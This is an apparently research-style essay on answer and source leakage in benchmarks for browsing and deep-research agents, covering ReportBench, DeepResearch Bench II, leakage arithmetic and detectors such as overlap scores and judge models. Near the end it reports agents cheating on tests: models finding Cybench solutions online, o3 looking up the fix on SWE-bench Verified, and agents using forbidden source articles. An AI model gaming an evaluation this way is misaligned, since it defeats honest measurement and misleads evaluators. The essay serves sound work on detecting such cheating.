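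People use a benchmark score to predict how an agent will do on questions outside the test, and many of those questions have no source page for the agent to find. For example, an exam forum won't contain the case of a patient who walks into a clinic tomorrow, and nobody has published a fix for a bug that appeared this morning.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Let $f$ be the share of questions for which a helpful page exists, $a$ the agent's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

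$$f a + (1 - f) b.$$

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time when there is such a page and 60% of the time when there isn't. If 30% of the test questions have one, it scores 70.5%. If only 2% of its users' questions have one, its accuracy for them is 60.7%. Provided that $a$ and $b$ are the same in both settings, the test overstates its accuracy by

$$(f_{\text{test}} - f_{\text{use}})(a - b),$$

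which in this example is 9.8 percentage points.

If users' questions have helpful pages as often as the test questions do, there is no overstatement and the objection is right. That may be roughly true for doctors who ask about published research. It is much less likely when the test uses exam questions, because students and companies have copied those all over the web. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often real questions have such pages, which will vary by use.

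### Would the page help if the test had never been written?

This question is a practical way to judge a page. The Velmouth newsletter would help anyone curious about the port's siren, even if HarbourQA didn't exist. The glassblower is a patient who exists only in an exam question, so the exam forum's discussion of the case is useful only for answering that question. Using a page that is useful only because of the test is a shortcut, in browsing tests as well as reasoning tests.

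If a page would help anyway, the second check is whether the evaluators meant the agent to have it. The honey abstract would be useful to a doctor, but PubMedQA withholds the abstract's conclusion by design. The table applies both checks to several invented pages.

| Page | Would it help if the test had never been written? | Is it a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the Velmouth newsletter | Yes, to anyone curious about the siren | Only if the test is about reasoning from the clues |
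| Forum reply that narrows the question to 50 papers | No, it helps only with that question | Yes |
| Exam forum discussing the glassblower | No, the patient is invented | Yes |
| Complete abstract about honey and coughs | Yes, to a doctor with the same question | Only if the test is about reasoning from the results |
| Newer version of a program with the bug fixed | Yes, to anyone using the old version | Only if the test is about finding the cause |
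| Another agent's search record for the question | No, except to people studying the agent | Yes |

This works only if "the test" includes any earlier exam that the benchmark copied. Otherwise, as with Han and colleagues' definition, an old page of exam questions would pass simply because it was online before the benchmark.

A page's date alone can't determine whether using it is a shortcut. In one experiment, Han and colleagues limited agents to pages from before the benchmark's release. Such a filter is easy to automate, but it lets in old exam pages and keeps out useful new articles. The filter also relied on dates in the search company's index, so undated pages could get through.

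Some pages contain both kinds of material. For example, the company behind the Medbullets questions publishes an expert explanation with each one. A general statement there about treating a disease would help any doctor, but a statement that a particular option is correct helps only someone with that question, so it makes sense to judge the two separately. The criterion is also difficult to apply to a page of real research that someone wrote because of the test. If a historian read the HarbourQA question and then wrote a good article about the Velmouth siren, the article wouldn't exist without the test, but its facts would be as useful as the newsletter's. An auditor should therefore judge the information on the page, not the author's reason for writing it.

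### When the context misleads

Recovered context can also lead an agent to the wrong answer, for example when a website lists a multiple-choice question's options in a different order from the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that this sometimes happens in cases of answer leakage and can mislead the agent at first, although it may correct itself after another turn or two. Unmarked discussion can cause the same confusion. If a student writes "it can't be B", an agent may rule out a different option that happens to be B in the test. Two of Wang and colleagues' medical benchmarks are MedQA, which has four options per question, and MedXpertQA, which has ten. If the order is random, a letter on the page refers to the same option in the test only one time in four on MedQA and one time in ten on MedXpertQA.

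Near-duplicate questions are another hazard. Exam writers often reuse a case but change the patient's age or a test result, which can change the correct answer. If the forum's glassblower is 25 and pregnant, the best treatment may differ from that of the 52-year-old in the test. Wang and colleagues tell their judge model not to count a page as answer leakage if its numbers, patient details or lab values differ from those in the test question. Han and colleagues include near-duplicates when they describe contamination. Wang's stricter rule seems better for measuring leaked answers, but it ignores pages that can still push an agent towards a particular answer, right or wrong.

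Forum replies can be wrong. Someone in the HarbourQA thread might confidently suggest a brewery, and two others might repeat it. The agent then sees three people agree, although two of them only repeated the first and none of them checked. A wrong reply can do more damage than an unhelpful one, because an agent that trusts it may stop looking. In the example with a million papers, suppose the reply about the workshop has an 80% chance of being right. An agent that never looks beyond the 50 papers will fail at least 20% of the time, however carefully it checks them.

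An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests how badly unhelpful pages can affect agents. It used a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp questions, with all the documents that supported the right answers removed. This left irrelevant pages and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without search tools, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. With search over the remaining documents, they averaged 6.2%. No benchmark material had leaked in this experiment, so the figures don't measure either kind of leakage.

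The makers conclude that unhelpful results draw agents away from correct answers they already know. The agents may also have become more reluctant to answer after searching for support and finding none. Either explanation would apply to an agent that recovers a near-duplicate question or a thread full of bad guesses. Wang and colleagues likewise found that recovering a question's wording didn't consistently improve accuracy, and they suggest that the wording may act as a partial or noisy hint.

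Agents can also overlook good evidence. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the model did worst when the relevant abstract was in the middle of the retrieved text. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how often agents used supporting evidence in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds of retrieving it. The four models with reported figures did so between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time. An agent could therefore open the Velmouth newsletter and keep searching without using the port's name. An auditor who counted opened pages would record a leak, even though the page had not affected the answer.

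## Tasks in which the source document is the reference answer

An agent that finds the abstract behind a PubMedQA question still has to turn a sentence into yes, no or maybe. In some newer tests, the agent writes a full report, and graders compare it with an article that experts have already published on the same subject. Both the task and the marking scheme come from that article, so an agent that finds it has even less to do, because the article is already an almost perfect answer.

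These tasks don't fit neatly into Wang and colleagues' three levels of leakage, because a report has no marked answer. The published article contains what the graders look for, but in ordinary prose.

### Surveys as answer keys

A survey article summarises the research on a topic and cites the papers it covers. *Deep Research* (2025), a review of the field, explains that surveys are popular for testing research agents because their reference lists have a clear structure to grade against. SurveyGen, one of the benchmarks it describes, contains more than 4,200 surveys.

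Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *ReportBench* from peer-reviewed surveys posted on arXiv since 2020. They gave a language model the full text and publication date of each survey and told it to write a request whose ideal answer would be that survey. This produced requests for 678 surveys, from which they chose 100. Some requests are a single sentence naming the field, while others list the methods and models the report should cover.

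Suppose the survey is called "Fog Signals on Inland Waterways: A Review" (an invented title), and the task is to write a report on acoustic warnings for river traffic using only papers published before March 2024. An agent that searches for those terms is likely to find the survey near the top of its results, because the task effectively describes it.

Li and colleagues set the date limit to the survey's most recent update so that agents would draw on the same literature as the survey and couldn't use the survey itself. But authors often revise a preprint several times. If the fog-signal survey first appeared in June 2022 and was last updated in March 2024, the 2022 version satisfies the date limit.

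Li and colleagues found that some models retrieved the original survey despite the limit, so they added a rule to each prompt that gives the survey's full title and tells the model not to refer to it. They don't report how often models retrieved the survey before or after this change.

The rule also leaks information. It gives the agent the exact title of a survey it would otherwise have to discover, "Fog Signals on Inland Waterways", and identifies that survey as the document the graders will use. Even an agent that follows the rule can get information from the title, such as that the report should be about inland waterways and not harbours.

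### How a leak would show up in the scores

ReportBench compares the references in an agent's report with those in the survey. Precision is the share of the agent's references that also appear in the survey, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the agent found. OpenAI's Deep Research had a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3%, while Google's equivalent had a precision of 14.5% and a recall of 3.6%. The surveys cite 153 papers on average, so each agent typically found about five.

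The low recall rules out copying on a large scale. If an agent had reproduced the complete reference list for four of the 100 surveys, its average recall would have been at least 4%. More selective copying would be much harder to detect. For example, an agent might usually cite ten papers, three of which are in the survey, but on one task in ten read the survey and take all ten references from it. Its average precision would rise from 30% to 37%, but its average recall, for surveys with 153 references, would rise only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Li and colleagues recommend treating recall as the secondary measure, which makes sense given how long the lists are, but this kind of leak inflates precision more than recall.

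Such an agent could follow the rule against referring to the survey and still take the survey's references, each of which would be a real paper on the right subject.

### Marking schemes taken from expert reports

Reference lists capture only part of a report's quality. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) also grade the content in *DeepResearch Bench II*. They collected 132 openly licensed expert articles, including academic reviews and institutional reports, and had a language model derive a task and a list of yes-or-no criteria from each. Human annotators and experts then spent more than 400 hours revising the results. The benchmark has 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task.

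Each criterion specifies the content a report must contain. For the fog-signal article, a criterion would require the report to attribute the decline of steam sirens to the cost of coal, not just to "give reasons for the decline". A judge model with no knowledge of fog signals can then grade the report, but an agent can also meet most of the criteria by paraphrasing the article.

Li and colleagues checked each marking scheme by using it to grade the article it came from. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for either factual recall or analysis, the model had to write the task and criteria again. This is a sensible way to catch invented criteria, but it also means that an agent that submitted the source article would score far higher than any of the eight systems they tested, the best of which met 45.4% of the criteria overall.

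They therefore treated any exposure to the article during research as answer leakage. They couldn't control what commercial agents searched, so they put a list of forbidden articles in the prompt. They then checked the reports, and where a report cited the source article and met a criterion, they excluded that result from the score and counted it towards the system's leakage rate.

| System | Recorded source leakage | Overall score |
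|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 13.20% | 39.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.54% | 41.98 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.67% | 45.40 |
| Tongyi | 2.32% | 29.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.90% | 44.60 |
| Doubao | 1.64% | 40.99 |
| Perplexity | 0.85% | 38.58 |
| Grok | 0.24% | 39.23 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 3.64%, which matches the average for the seven systems other than Gemini 3 Pro. The average for all eight is 3.42%.

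They don't say exactly what the percentages are out of. It can't be reports, because one report out of 132 would be 0.76%, and Grok's rate is only 0.24%. Criteria are more likely. In that case, Grok's rate would mean about 23 criteria, which could all have come from a single report, and Qwen's 13.20% would mean about 1,245. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how many reports involved a leak.

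They also miss any agent that read the article without citing it, and they may include facts that an agent first found elsewhere and then attributed to the article. The first problem is probably bigger, since an agent told not to use an article has a good reason not to cite it.

Excluding the leaked criteria doesn't fully correct the score if the agent also used the source article without citing it. For example, an agent might meet 30 of a task's 70 criteria (43%) without the article and 60 after reading it, but cite it for only ten. It would still score 83% (50 of 60) if the graders dropped those ten criteria, or 71% (50 of 70) if they counted them as failures.

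### Is an instruction enough?

Li and colleagues conclude from the low rates that the list of forbidden articles was somewhat effective. They may be right, but they didn't run the same systems without the list, so we can't tell how much difference it made. Agents might rarely have cited these articles anyway.

An agent can also break the rule accidentally. A search result may show only a shortened title or a repository address, and the agent may not recognise the article until it has opened the page and the text is already in its input. The instruction can require the agent to ignore what it has read, but nobody can check whether it did.

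*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) compared a small number of literature surveys written by Google's and OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had trouble identifying where their information came from and relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries instead of the original papers. If this is typical, agents tend to use the kind of document these benchmarks forbid, and here too their citations are weak evidence of whether they used one.

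Relying on an instruction to avoid the source document also means that the score reflects both obedience and research ability. An agent that obeys has to find dozens of facts in scattered sources, while one that doesn't can read them all in the source document. Qwen and Grok finished within 0.02 points of each other on DeepResearch Bench II, although Qwen's recorded leakage was 55 times as high. Even with the leaked criteria excluded, it's hard to know whether they are equally good at research.

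Blocking the article in the search and page-reading tools avoids most of this, because the agent never sees the text and doesn't have to be trusted to follow a rule. Li and colleagues strongly recommend blocking to anyone who has access to the tools. They publish the title, authors and address of every source article so that developers can block them, but an agent that read the list would also know exactly which article to look for.

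Outside evaluators often can't remove the source document from an agent's search results. The ReportBench researchers collected the OpenAI and Google reports by hand from the companies' websites, where the companies control the search. They also tested four ordinary models with a search service and page reader they had connected themselves. They could have removed the survey from those models' search results, but they describe only the instruction.

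Newer work has not settled on blocking the source article. The leaderboard page for Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, which now lists 130 tasks and a top score of 56.1%, says the model is "explicitly forbidden from consulting" the source article. That wording leaves open whether the tools enforce the ban. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 51.35 on the same benchmark. Its testers used the marking schemes and reference reports only for grading, and the agent could search the public web. Withholding the answer key from the agent is necessary, but the agent can still find the published article through search.

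Meituan's team did filter search results at an earlier stage, when they made tasks for training their own models. Some of these tasks come from a review article. To check that an agent could complete a task without the article, they searched for each fact in the marking scheme, removed the article from the results, and read the remaining pages. They kept a criterion if those pages fully supported it, and otherwise revised or dropped it. Benchmark designers who block a source need a similar check, because some facts may appear nowhere else, and no agent could then earn those marks honestly. Meituan's check covers only individual facts, and a limited search can't prove that a fact is unavailable. A page that had copied the fact from the article would also pass.

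### Forum answers, quiz clues and checked claims

This problem predates tasks that ask for research reports. ELI5, a 2019 dataset, consists of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In 2021, OpenAI tested WebGPT, an early model that could search and read web pages, on ELI5 questions and had people compare its answers with the highest-voted ones on Reddit. If a model in such a test can open the original thread, it can read the answer that its own will be compared with. Even if Reddit is blocked, the model could still find that answer in a blog post that quotes it.

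SearchQA (2017) takes its questions from J! Archive, a fan-run archive of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and supplies search-engine snippets for each one. The archive lists every clue with its correct response, so finding the right page is direct answer leakage. Discussions among quiz fans can also reveal answers. For example, a post about a recent episode might quote a clue about a silenced siren and complain that nobody thought of a dairy.

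Fact-checking datasets have a similar weakness. They often take a claim and its verdict from a professional fact-checker's article, and the system has to find evidence and reach the verdict itself. In 2022, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych called evidence leaked if it comes from an existing fact-check. Someone checking a new rumour wouldn't have such an article, because nobody would have written it yet.

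To address this, AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of 4,568 real claims, is designed to avoid evidence published after the claim, which should exclude the fact-checker's article. A date limit works better here than it does for ReportBench, because a fact-check almost always appears after the claim, whereas an early version of a survey can predate the cutoff set for that survey. The limit is less reliable for recurring rumours. If people claim every winter that a port has switched off its foghorn, last winter's fact-check predates this winter's claim and passes the filter.

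### Copies, summaries and later articles

All these defences depend on knowing which document to remove, but the same document is usually available in more than one place. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), another benchmark made from surveys, collected candidates from arXiv and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and had to remove duplicates because some surveys were on both. Removing duplicates from the dataset doesn't remove them from the web, where an agent may also find the journal's version, the author's own copy, or a translation.

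Designers can find exact copies of the source document with a phrase search, but summaries are harder to find. A press release about the fog-signal survey might give its main findings in different words, and a lecturer's slides might reproduce its central table without naming the survey.

Later articles cause the most trouble because they are legitimate sources in their own right. Suppose the original survey contains 50 facts that appear in the marking scheme, and each of three later surveys repeats 40% of them, independently of the others. An agent that reads all three will have seen

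$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 78\%$$

of the facts, or about 39, without opening the forbidden article. In practice, later surveys tend to repeat the same important findings, so the total would probably be lower. But these may also be the findings that a question writer is most likely to choose.

How designers select sources makes this worse. *DeepSurvey-Bench* selects influential surveys using citation thresholds adjusted for each survey's age. This helps ensure that the reference is good, but many traces of a widely cited survey's contents also appear across the web.

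Blocking every page that cites the source would remove too much useful literature. If the source is the main survey on fog signals, for example, most recent papers on the subject would cite it, and anyone researching fog signals would want to read them. Without those papers, the test would measure how well an agent can research a subject when the best literature is missing. A designer has to decide how much material borrowed from the source to tolerate, and that decision affects the score.

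The same problem arises when the source is an original experiment. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes tasks made from published scientific papers. The agent receives a description of what was known and unresolved before the study, but not of the study's method or outcome. An agent with web access might be able to find the paper from that description, along with any news coverage or follow-up study that mentions the result.

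### Grading against more than one document

Some designers avoid the problem by making sure that no single article is the answer. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and identified the questions that analysts regularly address in each type. A report on one producer might attribute its advantage to a gas field and a report on another to its sales network, but both have to show what the advantage is and whether it will last. The marking scheme rewards a report for covering these questions, whatever its conclusions.

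Each task still comes from one report, with the conclusions removed, so there is still a source to find. The researchers checked 980 runs by ten agents and found the source report's title in the search results or the pages the agent opened in 53 of them (5.4%). This count includes runs in which the agent saw only the title, so it doesn't measure how often the answer key leaked. The agents' reports from those 53 runs scored 0.7 points lower than expected (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.1), so there was no detectable benefit, although a small one is possible.

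The marking scheme probably explains some of this. The report behind a task covers only about 57% of the questions for its type, so copying it would leave large gaps. When the RubricAtlas researchers graded the agents only on questions that the source report addressed, average scores rose by 10.5 points. This increase shows that scores depend heavily on which document a marking scheme comes from. It isn't a leakage effect, because most of those agents had never come across the source.

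The prompt also told agents not to use other institutions' conclusions as evidence, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the marking scheme. The search tool had no date filter. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one field and one language.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) spreads the answer over a network of linked pages. A language model writes a broad request based on part of the network, along with one criterion for each link, such as whether the report explains how a company is related to its supplier. The agent sees only the request. If it opens one of the pages, it may learn about several links, but it has to find the others separately. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the much larger ResearchQA has 21,400 questions, with criteria drawn from published surveys and supplemented by others based on a language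 model's general knowledge. Finding one of these surveys would therefore help an agent meet some of the criteria, but not necessarily all of them.

Another option is to have experts write the tasks. In the original DeepResearch Bench, by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, specialists proposed 100 tasks, and the reference for each is a report that Google's research agent wrote in April 2025. The judge model gives both reports a total, and the agent's final score is

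$$\frac{S_{\text{agent}}}{S_{\text{agent}} + S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

An agent that submitted the reference report itself would score about 50%, because its total would equal the reference's. That would no longer be a leading result, as LongCat scored 55.25 in 2026. But the benchmark's public leaderboard shows every tested system's reports and scores, so later agents may be able to find a report there that scores higher than the reference. No such source document existed when the benchmark began.

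*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam into report tasks. Experts removed conclusions, proofs and anything else that gave away an answer, and wrote guidance for the judge model on what a good report should contain. No published article matches that guidance, but the experts based it on the original questions, answers and explanations. An agent that recognised the question behind a task and found a copy of it could therefore still learn much of what the guidance contains.

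## Detecting recovered wording and sources in search records

An auditor has to examine an agent's search record to find out whether the agent recovered a question's wording or source. A single run can include dozens of queries, hundreds of result addresses and the text of many pages, which is too much for people to read closely across a whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore automated the work, using address patterns to find metadata leakage, a text comparison to find question-context leakage, and a judge model to find answer leakage.

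### Address patterns

The software checks every address a search returns against a list of patterns for hosting sites, exam sites and benchmark names. It counts the step as metadata leakage if any address matches a pattern.

Some of these patterns are precise. For example, an address containing "medbullets_op5" almost certainly belongs to the dataset. Others are very broad, including the words "test", "question" and "quiz", and all of GitHub. "Test" is a particularly poor clue in medicine because software that looks for those four letters anywhere in an address would flag pages about blood tests and testosterone. It would also flag any address containing "latest".

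Chance matches add up quickly because each search returns ten results. If 1% of ordinary addresses happen to match a pattern, the probability that a search returns at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out some sites with benchmark questions, so they may undercount metadata leakage. Their broad patterns could also lead them to overcount it, and they don't estimate the size of either error.

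They also treat a match as a sign that the agent was looking for the dataset. But an ordinary query can return a dataset page, as in the HarbourQA example, so the query's wording is better evidence of what the agent was looking for.

Address patterns can't identify a source document such as the Velmouth newsletter unless someone has put its address on the list.

### The overlap score

To find question-context leakage, Wang and colleagues look for the longest unbroken run of text that appears in both the question $q$ and the retrieved text $d$. They divide its length by the length of the question:

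$$\text{overlap}(q, d) = \frac{\text{length of the longest run shared by } q \text{ and } d}{\text{length of } q}$$

A score of 1 means that the page contains the whole question. Software usually counts characters, but counting words makes the method easier to follow. The HarbourQA question has 36 words:

"A port replaced its fog bell with a steam siren after a collier struck a mail boat. Two years later the council silenced the siren because one local business complained. What kind of business was it?"

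The table shows how five invented pages would score, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Page | Text on the page | Longest shared run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework thread | The question, word for word | 36 words | 1.00 |
| Lightly edited copy | "A port replaced its fog bell with a steam siren after a coal ship struck a mail boat. Two years later the town council silenced the siren because one local business complained. What kind of business was it?" | 15 words | 0.42 |
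| Museum page about a lightship | "The lightship returned with a steam siren after a refit in 1902." | 6 words | 0.17 |
| Paraphrase | "After a coal boat hit a mail steamer, one harbour swapped its fog bell for a steam-powered horn. The town switched it off two years later when a single firm objected. Which trade was the firm in?" | 3 words | 0.08 |
| First part of the Velmouth newsletter | "On the night of 3 November 1886 the Anne Pell, laden with coal for the gasworks, ran down the packet Swift off Velmouth pier. Within the year the harbour board had taken out the old warning bell and installed a siren driven by steam from the pumping house." | 1 word | 0.03 |

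The edited copy differs from the question in only two places, but it scores less than half as much as the exact copy. Only the longest run of matching words counts, so the score reflects the 15 at the end and ignores the 12 at the beginning and the 8 in the middle. Changing one word in the middle of an exact copy would cut its score to 0.50, and changing five evenly spaced words would cut it to 0.17, the same score as the lightship page.

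An agent would learn as much from the paraphrase as from the exact copy, and more from the newsletter, because it names the port. Yet the paraphrase and the newsletter both score lower than a museum page about a different subject. No cut-off can fix this, because one low enough to catch the newsletter would also catch nearly every page in English. The newsletter's longest match is a single common word such as "the".

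The definition of question-context leakage includes source documents, but the overlap score detects them only when the question repeats their wording. For example, a PubMedQA abstract whose title is the question would score 1.

Wang and colleagues say that a higher score means the question was more likely to be on the page, but the paper doesn't give the cut-off for counting a leak. The edited copy in the table would count as a leak with a cut-off of 0.4 but not 0.5. It's also unclear whether the "question" includes the answer options. Suppose an exam question has 60 words of text followed by 40 words of options, and a website prints the same question with the options in a different order. If the calculation includes the options, a perfect copy of the question text scores only about 0.6.

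### The judge model's two conditions

A high overlap score doesn't show whether the page also contained the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore give a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the retrieved text, the question and its correct answer. The judge must explain its reasoning before deciding whether the text meets two conditions. The text must contain long, continuous passages of the original question, word for word, and it must explicitly pair them with the correct answer or the label of the correct option, as a flashcard or an answered forum post would.

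The homework thread meets only the first condition, but it would meet both if someone had replied "a dairy". The judge should reject the second part of the newsletter, which doesn't repeat the question.

These rules keep ordinary research from counting as answer leakage, but they can miss an answer on a separate page from its question. Suppose a quiz site prints the HarbourQA question as number 17 on one page and "17. Dairy" on another. Neither page meets both conditions, but an agent that opens both can match the question to its answer. Wang and colleagues point out that questions and labels can be in different places. To catch this, a judge would need to see all the pages from a run together.

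The judge's decision also affects the count of question-context leakage. The researchers remove cases of answer leakage from the wording matches, so a step counts as question-context leakage when

$$\text{overlap}(q, d) \ge \theta \quad \text{and the judge finds no leaked answer,}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unstated cut-off. If the judge overlooks an answer printed beside the question, the step remains in the question-context group. If it wrongly reports an answer, a real case of question-context leakage disappears from the group.

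Missing even a few cases of answer leakage can make recovered wording look more useful than it is. Suppose agents are right 60% of the time after finding only the wording and 95% of the time after finding the answer. If one in ten cases in the question-context group is really answer leakage, the group's accuracy will be 63.5% instead of 60%.

Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the judge model, compared with $384 on running Alibaba's agent for their main experiments.

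### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, which ReportBench applied to references, can also describe how accurate a detector is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all detections}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all real leaks}}$$

Wang and colleagues measured the detector's precision and recall only for answer leakage. On MedQA, people reviewed the 39 steps that the detector had flagged. Its precision was 94.87%, which implies that 37 were correct. On Medbullets, people labelled the first 160 questions by hand, so recall could be measured too. Precision was 100% and recall was 83.3%.

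The detector's recall of 83.3% on part of Medbullets is based on very few cases. It flagged only ten steps in the whole dataset, so it must have found either 5 of 6 real leaks or 10 of 12. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to nearly 100% for 5 of 6, and 52% to 98% for 10 of 12.

If the 83.3% figure holds for all of Medbullets, the detector missed about two cases of answer leakage. Both could be among the 18 steps that Wang and colleagues counted as question-context leakage on this benchmark, in which case they would make up a ninth of those steps.

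Recall on MedQA is unknown because nobody checked the steps the detector didn't flag. Researchers from CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations warn about this problem in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They recommend that auditors also review a sample of cases their software didn't flag.

A purely random sample would need to be large. The MedQA runs had roughly 8,300 steps. If auditors checked 300 unflagged steps and found no leaks, up to about 1% of such steps could still contain one. That would be as many as 80 missed leaks, twice the number the detector found. Checking steps where leaks are likely, such as those with a high overlap score or a suspicious address, would be more efficient. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues similarly suggest running a broad search first and having people label what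 it finds.

None of this shows how accurate the overlap score is. To measure that, people would have to label a sample of steps for recovered wording and recovered sources separately, ideally without seeing the score. The source labels would probably show that the score fails to detect many recovered sources.

### Two simpler rules

Han and colleagues used a much simpler detector for answer leakage. It counts a question as contaminated if the URL of any retrieved page contains "huggingface" and part of the benchmark's name, such as "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. The detector doesn't check the page's content, so a match doesn't establish whether the page contained the tested question or any answers.

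Short name fragments cause both false matches and missed copies. A Hugging Face dataset about athletes' injuries would match because "athletes" contains "hle", while a copy of the exam named "expert-questions" wouldn't match. The published code is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "HLE-copy" unless another part of the program had converted addresses to lower case. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the detector covers only a narrow range of pages. For a proper audit, they recommend searching the retrieved text for exact questions and having both language models and people review the runs.

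An audit's result can depend heavily on such choices. Han and colleagues found that Google's agent almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. A year later, Wang and colleagues checked pages from any site and found answer leakage for most of the MedQA questions they gave to Google's Gemini Deep Research. The two studies used different agents and benchmarks, but a detector limited to Hugging Face pages could have missed most of the leaks that Wang and colleagues found.

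The audit in *Glasseek* counts external leakage only if the address check on the agent's requests and the judge model's check on the returned text are both positive. *Glasseek* treats these cases as answer leakage, although a close match with the question doesn't by itself show that the page contained an answer.

Requiring two positive checks greatly reduces false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs contain a leak. The address check catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of clean runs, while the judge catches 90% and flags 5% of clean runs. The address check alone would produce 24 correct detections and 97 false alarms. If the two checks make errors independently, requiring both would leave about 22 correct detections and 5 false alarms.

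The drawback is that a leak counts only if it matches both descriptions. If an agent finds the unanswered homework thread through an ordinary query about fog signals, its request doesn't name a benchmark or a dataset site, so the run wouldn't count even if the judge recognised the question at once.

*Glasseek* defines its leakage rate in two ways. The main text requires both checks to be positive, but a table caption describes the rate as the share of runs "attempting to access benchmark-related artifacts", which could include runs where the agent found nothing.

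| Detector | What it examines | Would it find the homework thread? | Would it find the newsletter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Addresses | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, address patterns | Addresses in search results | Only if the site is on the list | No |
| Wang and colleagues, overlap score | Retrieved text | Yes | No |
| *Glasseek* | Requests and retrieved text | Only if the request matches a pattern | No |

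### Source lists

The simplest way to detect a source document is to ask question writers to record the address and title of each page they used and save a copy of its text. An auditor can then look for these in the search record.

The same article may be available at other addresses, and a saved copy lets the auditor recognize it there by applying the longest-run method to the source instead of the question. If a retrieved page shares 20 consecutive words with the Velmouth newsletter, it probably contains part of the newsletter or a quotation from it. A fixed number of words works better than a percentage because one copied paragraph may be only a small part of a long article. This method would still miss a summary in different words.

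RubricAtlas and DeepResearch Bench II have already used source lists in a limited way. RubricAtlas checks for titles, and DeepResearch Bench II checks for citations. Both methods can identify sources that share little wording with the task.

A source list can guide an agent to the answers, so benchmark makers should keep it where auditors can use it after the run but the agent can never search it. For the same reason, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises benchmark developers to consider sharing solution write-ups only on request.

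A fixed collection of documents makes the comparison easier still. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the live web with a human-verified collection for questions from BrowseComp. Each document in such a collection can have a permanent label, so an auditor can look up whether the search returned the one behind a question. The fixed collection also lets researchers measure how much retrieval matters. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a search model that compares meaning. This difference reflects better retrieval and doesn't measure leakage, since agents are supposed to find the supporting documents.

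### Matching meaning instead of wording

Without a source list, an auditor can compare the meaning of the question and the page. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

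This would probably detect the paraphrase in the table above, and it should rank the newsletter well above an article about cooking. It would be less reliable at distinguishing the newsletter from a general history of fog signals, which covers the same subject but doesn't mention Velmouth.

A judge model could make a finer distinction by checking the clues one at a time. The HarbourQA question has four clues: a steam siren replaced a fog bell, a collier struck a mail boat, the council silenced the siren two years later, and a business had complained. The first part of the newsletter confirms the first two for the same port. A general history might mention sirens replacing bells, but it wouldn't connect them with the right collision. Pages that confirm several clues about one event are good candidates for highly specific context.

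Even this method can't prove that the question writer used a particular page. An old newspaper report of the collision could confirm the same clues even if the writer never saw it. The method would therefore find pages that confirm the clues as the source does, which may be what matters most when the test is about reasoning from the clues.

The judge in *Glasseek* comes closest to this kind of matching because its instructions go beyond keyword overlap. But it looks for text that matches the question, and the audit counts a match only if the agent's request also looked suspicious. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested matching by meaning, so their results don't show how well it would work on source documents.

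### Reviewing what the agent says and does

An agent's reasoning and actions can also show that it searched for a test or its source. CAISI's evaluators have the most published experience in looking for this behavior, and CAISI built a tool that uses language models to review agents' logs.

CAISI's staff began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models. One version flagged every internet search, and people then checked the results and refined the rules. It's easier to remove false alarms than to discover behaviour the models never flagged. The staff also found that the models did better with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

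Giving the reviewers the intended solutions was particularly helpful, and CAISI reports that it significantly improved their reliability. Before that, they had been raising false alarms on hacking challenges in Cybench, where an agent has to find a secret string. Designers hide these strings in many ways, so legitimate solutions can look suspicious. Similarly, a reviewer looking for recovered sources should probably have the source list and the question writer's notes.

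The tool found leaks, mostly of complete solutions. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and one involving an older OpenAI model, o3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it found two cases in which o3 had looked up newer code containing the fix. People confirmed all six cases, but CAISI cautions that the tool may have missed others.

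One finding is closer to question-context leakage because the model, Anthropic's Opus 4, recovered related material without retrieving the answer. It looked at changes made after the bug report in the history of the software it was supposed to fix, including a change to the tests related to the bug. It found these changes in files supplied with the task rather than through a web search, and CAISI found no case in which it saw the official fix.

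These cases also show that searching for suspicious words isn't enough. When o3 downloaded the code change that fixed its bug, it called this "a lesson". In one GPT-5 case, the clearest evidence was a command that searched a downloaded page for text in the format of the secret string. A reviewer can recognise that command's purpose even if the model never explains it.

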